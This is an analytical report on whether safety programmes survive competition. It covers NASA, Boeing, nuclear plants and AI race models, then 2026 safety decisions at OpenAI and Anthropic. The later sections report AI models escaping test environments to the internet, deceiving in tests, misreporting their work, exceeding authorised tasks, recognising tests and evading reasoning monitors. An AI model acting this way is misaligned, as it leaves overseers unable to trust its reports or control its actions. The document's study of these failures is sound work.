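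| Published safety framework | Yes, if it delays a launch | Weakly, because leaders interpret it and can rewrite it | Yes, if a model crosses a threshold | Outsiders can check the wording but rarely the decisions | Perhaps, but companies seldom explain their decisions |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Staff time and possible delay | Partly, since work is supposed to wait for a review | Yes, if reviewers look for faults | Partly, as Transluce can read some of them | None made public |
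| OpenAI's automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | Yes, in computing and lost time | Yes, in software | Yes, each stop is a recorded failure | No published test of the stop itself | It halts the run before managers can argue |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic | Yes, in secrets and public criticism | Partly, because Anthropic can end the access | Yes, and METR has published criticism | They are the outside check | No known case yet |

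Annual training is the weakest evidence of a safety culture, because a company can report that all its staff completed the course whether or not they learned anything. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health shows how to improve it. The researchers tested staff with fake emails and published the results, which were disappointing. A climate survey is better evidence than training records, but managers can ignore answers they dislike.

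The automatic stop and the embedded evaluators do best on the five tests, but neither passes all of them. The stop doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, but the public has only OpenAI's description of it. METR can criticise Anthropic publicly but can't stop anything. If an embedded evaluator regularly tested the stop and published how often it failed, the two together would pass all five.

Published frameworks are the hardest to classify. Their rules can force a company to admit that a model is dangerous, but the leaders who want to launch the model also decide what the rules require. Companies have also withdrawn some of their pledges. A framework would pass more of the tests if the company published every decision it made under the framework, including those where leaders overruled their advisers.

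### Where the tests mislead

Some sincere measures fail these tests. Checking that a test environment has no route to the internet takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, yet it would probably have prevented the break-ins through Irregular's evaluations. A new programme may not have had time to change a decision. A scheme for staff to report their own mistakes may work only if outsiders cannot see the original reports, as with NASA's programme for pilots.

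Measures adopted for show can also reduce risk. A shielded needle protects a nurse whether the hospital bought it out of concern for her or to avoid a lawsuit. Similarly, sealing test environments can reduce risk even if a developer does it to impress investors. There is therefore good reason to judge measures near the top of the hierarchy of controls mainly by whether they work. Motives matter more for measures that rely on judgement, such as a launch review, because reviewers who know that nobody wants a refusal will probably find reasons to approve.

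Companies could also learn to pass the tests. A developer might announce an unrealistic launch date so that it could later claim to be delaying the launch for safety. An auditor would have a fair chance of discovering this by asking staff when they first thought the date was unrealistic, but the public would not.

Meyer and Rowan noticed that people who publicly commit themselves to an official procedure often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. An AI company may appoint a safety team mainly to satisfy regulators, but the people it hires may take the job seriously. They can then hold executives to promises that were meant to reassure the public.

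## Have safety programmes elsewhere survived competitive pressure?

A company can adopt a safety measure sincerely and still let it gradually weaken once deadlines tighten. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied hazardous industries, tried to explain why this happens even when nobody decides to take more risk.

### How practice drifts

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the business fails. Beyond the second, staff have more to do than they can manage, and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Within these boundaries people have a lot of freedom, because no procedure covers every situation. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike by following all their rules.

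Staff use this freedom to try small variations in their work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations alone would have no overall direction, but managers favour those that save money and staff favour those that save effort. Together, these preferences move the work away from bankruptcy and exhaustion and towards the limit of what is safe.

People would stop if they could see that edge. They usually can't, because a hazardous system has several layers of protection, and when one layer fails nothing happens. Suppose four departments each run one layer, and each layer fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. One department saves money by letting its layer fail half the time, and the risk rises to 1 in 2,000, which still looks small. If the other three do the same, the risk is 1 in 16. Each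 department made a modest saving that seemed safe as long as the others did their job. (These figures are invented.)

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traces the disaster to many separate decisions. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and the company had moved the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. He thinks that even if someone had closed the doors that day, another ordinary mistake would probably have caused an accident later.

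In Rasmussen's diagram, safety culture campaigns push work back from the edge of safe operation. He warns that they work only while they continue, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. The effects of a culture programme with an end date are therefore likely to fade. Wider safety margins have a different drawback, because people adapt to them, as drivers may do with better brakes. Rasmussen prefers to make the edge visible and let people practise working near it. An AI company could do this, for example, by planting harmless faults in its test environments.

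Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, so it cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that his explanation is coherent, but it is not independent evidence for his assumptions because it is built on them.

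### Challenger and Columbia

Rasmussen explains why practice moves in one direction, and Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster explains how intelligent people can watch this happen and see nothing wrong. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

NASA first found a scorched O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. When a later flight came back with slightly worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the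 History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, also describes how poor communication between layers of the organisation, which she called structural secrecy, made the problem worse.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers pushed back, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

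The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled that disagreement. If the engineers were right that the risk was about 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still about 79% (0.99^24). A few dozen successful launches, whether of shuttles or AI models, are therefore weak evidence about a risk of that size.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, created a new safety office at headquarters and stopped flying for more than two years. In February 2003, after 87 more missions, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing.

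The foam had much the same history as the O-rings. The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study of the cause but let the next two flights go ahead before it was due. The second was Columbia's final flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

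Investigators of the Columbia disaster said that the lessons of Challenger had been "undone over time", the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. The shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade, and NASA had cut staff and handed much of the work to a contractor. The safety office formally remained, but safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. NASA was also trying to finish a main stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the investigators, who listed schedule pressure and years of limited resources among the causes and said NASA's culture mattered as much as the foam that struck the shuttle.

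The redesigned boosters, by contrast, worked on every remaining flight until the shuttle retired in 2011. NASA had changed the joint itself, so the fix did not rely on later managers choosing each year to protect it. The independence of the safety staff depended on budgets and on people's willingness to listen, and it did not last. NASA had no commercial rival for most of this time, so tight budgets and a deadline can be enough to undo a reform even without competition.

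The US Navy did better with its submarines. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies every part of a submarine that keeps water out. *Reflections on safety* notes that no certified submarine has sunk since. USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified because of schedule pressure. Submarine construction also improved in other ways over these decades, so SUBSAFE probably deserves only part of the credit. But under SUBSAFE, the people who decide whether to certify a submarine don't run its schedule, an independence that NASA's safety staff lacked.

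### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model that airlines were buying quickly. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing then reorganised much of its safety work. In 2019 the board set up a permanent safety committee, engineers began to report to a chief engineer instead of to the business units, and staff got an online portal, Speak Up, for reporting concerns confidentially. In 2020 the company gave the board power to take back bonuses from executives involved in safety violations. The same year the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The company appointed a chief safety officer in 2021.

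On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines Boeing MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had removed the panel for a repair, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it or recorded its removal. US crash investigators later blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. Boeing was raising MAX production at the time.

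An expert panel appointed by the FAA was already studying Boeing's safety culture, as Congress had ordered after the crashes. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, held over 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel did not investigate the Alaska flight, but its findings show how far the reforms had reached.

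| Reform | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up portal | Staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, whose reports Boeing did not consistently log |
| Protection from retaliation | The manager investigating a report could also decide the pay and discipline of the person who made it |
| Safety management system | Many staff did not know its purpose, and employees in every type of job doubted that it would last |
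| Training for the system | Boeing counted how many people finished it, not what they could do |
| Safety in executive pay | Product safety made up about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus |
| Separate unit for staff who approve designs on the FAA's behalf | Interference became harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings |

Most of these reforms were still in place in 2024 but had not reached the people who build the planes. After the crashes, Boeing concentrated its changes on engineers and design, where the MAX software had gone wrong, but the 2024 failure began on the factory floor. The panel also found that Boeing had lost experienced staff during the pandemic, and that staff at different sites understood the safety system differently. Boeing told employees that the new system would not disturb its older safety processes, and the panel thought this made the new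 system less likely to last.

Boeing's commitment was never very strong. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a formal safety system "to be small". In 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement over earlier violations, but the FAA accepted the system only after the crashes. Such systems were still voluntary for manufacturers when the panel reported, according to a Senate Commerce Committee statement, though the FAA made them compulsory soon afterwards. Boeing promised to learn from the panel's findings, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, and its chief executive urged staff to speak up, which does little for those who already want to but don't trust the reporting channel.

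### Profits, forecasts and accidents

Cases like NASA and Boeing are famous because they went wrong. Economists have looked for the same pattern in hundreds of ordinary companies.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at workplaces whose owners had just met or barely beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts with rates at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Share prices tend to fall sharply when a company misses its forecast, so a company heading for a narrow miss has a strong reason to increase its profit slightly. The companies that only just met or beat their forecasts had about 12% more injuries (Magelssen, 2017, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*). They also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in optional spending, which can include training and supervision.

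The comparison group included both weaker and stronger performers, so the gap is hard to explain by wealth alone. But the study could not assign forecasts at random, and managers who always chase targets might run more dangerous workplaces for other reasons. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, at companies with many government contracts, and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. In each case, someone has a reason or a right to resist the cuts.

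Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied companies short of money by matching US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned each workplace. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries were associated with earlier debt but not later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

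They then used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in oil prices. Each affected some companies and not others. The results imply that one standard deviation more cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that each test leaves room for other explanations, but a single hidden factor could explain all three results only if it distorted them in the same direction.

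Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less, with market value about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the injury rate. Companies short of cash apparently cut safety spending even though it was probably worth the money, because the savings were immediate and the benefits were slow and hard to measure.

Airline accidents are a closer test than workplace injuries. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profits predicted its accidents the following year, controlling for the number and length of flights and other operating conditions. Lower profits predicted more accidents, mainly at small and medium-sized airlines. Rose counted all accidents because fatal ones were too rare to study alone, averaging about one per airline every six years.

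Madsen's later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. He found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than usual, according to BYU, his university. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the airline's goal. This result fits the forecast study better than Rose's does. Perhaps managers take the most risks when a target is just within reach, and those at an airline in deep trouble have stopped trying to hit it. Airline regulation and technology also changed between the two periods, so both results could be right.

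The 12% figure would not transfer to AI developers, but the mechanism might, because managers there can also cut monitoring or testing to meet a deadline with no immediate sign of harm. Frontier developers have raised enormous sums, so a launch date or a rival's announcement probably matters more to them than a shortage of cash. Rapid growth may matter too, since Cohn and Wardlaw mention inexperienced staff and excessive workloads at fast-growing companies as another possible cause of injuries.

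### The nuclear plants that were sold

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that competition need not damage safety. From the late 1990s, many American states stopped fixing electricity prices, and about half the country's reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power on an open market. Critics expected the new owners to cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety at the reactors that were sold with safety at those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales, so that nationwide improvements would not be mistaken for effects of the sales.

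The plants that changed hands did no worse, and seemed to do better, on unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. They also produced much more electricity. Hausman (2014), writing for the London School of Economics, suggests that a plant that sells its power on the open market loses a lot of money whenever it shuts down, so its owners have good reason to maintain it well. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, which weakened that incentive.

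The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their points in *Comment* (2019). Even in Lei and Tsai's analysis, selling the plants did not make them measurably less safe. A study described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison also found no widespread safety lapses after the deregulation of US airlines and railways and Britain's nuclear industry, but it warned that rapid changes in management and staffing could be dangerous.

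Hausman cautions that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumes that small events are correlated with it. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She thinks the incentive might fail at a plant close to retirement, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

The cost of an outage encourages owners to do maintenance when neglect would soon stop the plant, but it can also discourage inspections for slow, hidden damage. In late 2001 the regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner, a regulated utility, argued for more time, and the regulator let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

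### When does a programme last?

Michigan's programme against bloodstream infections lasted beyond the initial enthusiasm. Pronovost and his colleagues reported in 2010 that the average rate was still only about 1.1 infections per 1,000 catheter days three years after the programme began. Most of the original units were still taking part and counting infections. But hospitals do not win patients by inserting catheters faster than their neighbours, and washing hands and covering the patient takes only minutes, so the programme's survival does not show that a safety programme can last under competitive pressure.

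Competition can make it profitable to skip a safety check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check delays a product by a week, which costs the company $10 million. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million, or $5 million on average. A manager who considers only the company's money will skip the check, even if the accident would also cost other people billions.

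The decision changes if the safe choice soon pays for itself. If skipping the check also caused breakdowns costing $6 million on average, the check would save $11 million and be worth the delay. The nuclear plants are in roughly this position. A large but distant loss has much less effect. The MAX crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, and five years later a plane still left its factory without the bolts.

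The calculation also changes if rivals face the same rule. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million cost comes from customers switching to a faster competitor. If every company has to wait a week, the check costs only $2 million. None of the studies above tested this directly. The nearest evidence is the weaker link between earnings targets and injuries in heavily unionised industries, where many competitors have to bargain over safety.

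An outsider with the power to stop work can have the same effect. If an inspector has a 10% chance of finding the skipped check and would then halt production at a cost of $100 million, skipping it costs another $10 million on average. After the Alaska Airlines failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. Boeing also made safety and quality 60% of the bonus score in its commercial aircraft division in 2024.

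| Programme | Does the safe choice pay soon? | Do rivals face the same rule? | Can an outsider stop the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after Challenger | No, delays put the programme's funding at risk | No direct rival | Not in practice | The new boosters lasted, but independent safety oversight did not |
| Boeing, 2019–2023 | Rarely on the factory floor | Partly, but safety systems were voluntary | Yes, but the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's staff | Reforms did not reach the factory |
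| Nuclear plants after their sale | Yes, if neglect soon causes an outage | Yes | Yes | No measurable decline |
| SUBSAFE | Not in money | No commercial rival | Yes, by refusing certification | No certified submarine lost |
| Michigan's hospitals | Partly, since infections are expensive to treat | No race to be fastest | Not for catheters | Low infection rates lasted at least three years |

Five cases cannot prove that these conditions are enough. SUBSAFE and the nuclear plants had someone with the authority to say no, and both did well, but nuclear operators also had INPO's inspections. An outsider's authority can weaken over time. The FAA could have stopped Boeing before 2024, and the nuclear regulator could have closed Davis-Besse on the date it first chose, but both accepted the company's reasons for carrying on.

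## Are AI developers' safety measures surviving competition?

When an AI developer slows down for safety, its rivals are free to carry on. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety developers maintain when they race each other.

### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds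 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team holds back as long as:

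s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore keep its safety level at Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70% with a lead of 0.3 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that the same lead allows. Adding teams usually increases the danger because it makes a close second more likely. If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

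If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, those figures fall to 50% and 80%, so Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes races more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that this holds only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Otherwise, information makes races safer on balance, because teams may discover that they are far apart and have less reason to cut corners.

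Some of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly in 2026. It has a single finish and one winner, whereas several companies sell AI models at once and replace them every few months, so losing a round is far from ruinous. A team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, while a real company can become more careful after an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. That may be true of a catastrophe, but the attack on Hugging Face damaged OpenAI's reputation more than its rivals', which gave OpenAI a selfish reason to take care. The model describes long tests, expensive monitoring and pauses much better than it describes precautions that hardly slow a company down, such as checking that a test environment is sealed.

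The narrow lead is realistic, though. According to Mowshowitz, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of one another on the Artificial Analysis capability index in the week Anthropic listed on the stock market in November.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a newer model with today's companies in mind, in which three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing each laboratory may use for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories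 would race at that speed. The figures therefore describe a scenario and are not predictions.

The comparisons within the model are more useful. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. In the model, the White House accord does not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits without reducing any company's incentive to speed up. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the commercial prize, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the harm it risks.

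A company may also keep racing even when it expects the race to leave it worse off. In another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, this happens once the number of firms passes a certain threshold. So an executive can sincerely warn about the race while taking part in it.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Testing time is easy to cut under pressure. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.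 That is plausible for tests that software can run, but one of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's safeguards could prevent less of the harm. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

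This reasoning works for some kinds of misuse, because a criminal whom OpenAI turns away could use the other model. It doesn't work for agents that escape from their test environments. If a rival's agents break into one company, OpenAI's agents do no less damage by breaking into another. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, but the clause makes the framework depend partly on the least careful large developer.

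Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but now said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). It said the policy environment had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth. Its new position is close to the leader's strategy in the race model, where a team can be as safe as its lead allows. With rivals a few points behind, Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead, and it decides what counts as one.

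Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should publish rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products, because mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually answer the open questions. By that standard, a revision is welcome if it reflects something the company has learned about the risks. Anthropic cited politics and competitors as the reasons for its February revision, so it is hard to count as progress.

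### OpenAI's pauses and the model that followed

OpenAI's restraint in the second half of 2026 took time and staff. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it also moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reported.

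Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when a research model got online during training on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet.

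In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably stays within its limits. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so shelving this model probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost to hold back one that was dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

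About seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promoted the model on quality and price, claiming that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that the new model did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

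Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore kept a worse model off the market, but it doesn't seem to have raised OpenAI's standard. The replacement scored about the same as the model already on sale, and it still had problems with honest reporting to users, one of the two weaknesses OpenAI had named in September. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since more capable models are harder to control. OpenAI did publish these results itself, and says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet.

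### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if he was not satisfied with progress on security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from training models to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. According to Mathur, it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

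Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also said it had held up the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, but it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

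The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record, which raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares by that evening for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

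That disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. It also means the November essay presented something investors already knew as if it were new. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay was deliberate rather than ordinary slippage. The METR staff working inside Anthropic would be well placed to check, if the company let them publish the dates.

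### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Amodei worries that companies will use each new model to build its successor before anyone understands the new model. He wants a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model for research on improving its successors for 60 to 90 days after training. Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day restriction that exempts work on security, alignment and safety.

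Anthropic will wait 14 days, which is 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks every developer should wait. The gap is a rough measure of how competition affects a company that believes in waiting. A company with a 90-day lead would use up about a sixth of it by waiting 14 days, and most or all of it by waiting 60 to 90 days. If every rival also waited, the lead would be unaffected. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so some of the gap may come from ordinary caution about a new rule.

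Even a 14-day wait could be useful if staff spend it testing the model, but the exemption will be hard to apply because research on making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable, and Anthropic classifies the projects itself. An outside evaluator could sample the projects that used the model during the wait and publish how many looked like capability research.

### What caused the restraint?

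| Measure | What came before it | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security | Attack on Hugging Face | Reassigning them |
| OpenAI halts training and tool use with its most capable models | Escape on 20 September | Nothing, since training has resumed |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access | The same escape and earlier ones | Reopening connections that engineers deliberately closed |
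| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor test results, days after OpenAI disclosed the escape | Nothing, since GPT-6.2 has replaced it |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No specific incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic deciding that it is ready |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in capability research | Public debate about AI building its successors | An internal decision |

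OpenAI's pauses came soon after its accidents. California did not sue until 16 November, so the lawsuit cannot have caused most of these measures, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble earlier. Internal tests prompted the decision on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI made it at a time when releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have looked reckless.

Conviction is harder to measure, and Anthropic's record gives mixed evidence of it. Amodei led the company both when it promised in 2023 to halt dangerous work and when it dropped that promise in February 2026. Over that period, his beliefs about the danger probably changed less than the political climate did. After a summer of break-ins, the same leadership delayed a model. This suggests outside events had a lot of influence. But Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably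 giving up much of a lead of several months. It did so before the summer's break-ins became public, so accidents and bad publicity can't explain all of the company's restraint.

Competition for staff can also push companies towards safety. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but argues that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by racing to build powerful AI itself. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators but has yet to keep its own in full. Companies seem to copy a commitment faster than they carry out its expensive details.

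The engineering changes are the most likely to outlast public attention. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and once staff are used to working there, moving the work back would take some effort. Staff transfers are much easier to reverse, although Rojas reports that the earlier transfers are indefinite. Scripps News notes that Anthropic now also has to manage Wall Street's expectations. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue, which should make it somewhat easier to defend a delay to shareholders.

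OpenAI has put off its own listing until at least 2027, citing safety, so it does not yet face quarterly forecasts. But it is still under pressure to show growth because it is raising money from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Proposals to slow down together

If restraint puts one company at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In June Anthropic suggested that governments and developers create a way to decide jointly when to slow or pause. It admitted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination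 to pace automated research*. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause, and some signatories doubted that pacing would work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree not to pass certain thresholds, based partly on perplexity, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports, from figures he published, that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, these models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further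 transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of around 50%.

A seemingly small change in the measure can therefore matter a lot, so a threshold would need to be precise even though scores are hard to compare between companies. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. It is also undecided what milestone would allow raising it, how to measure that milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

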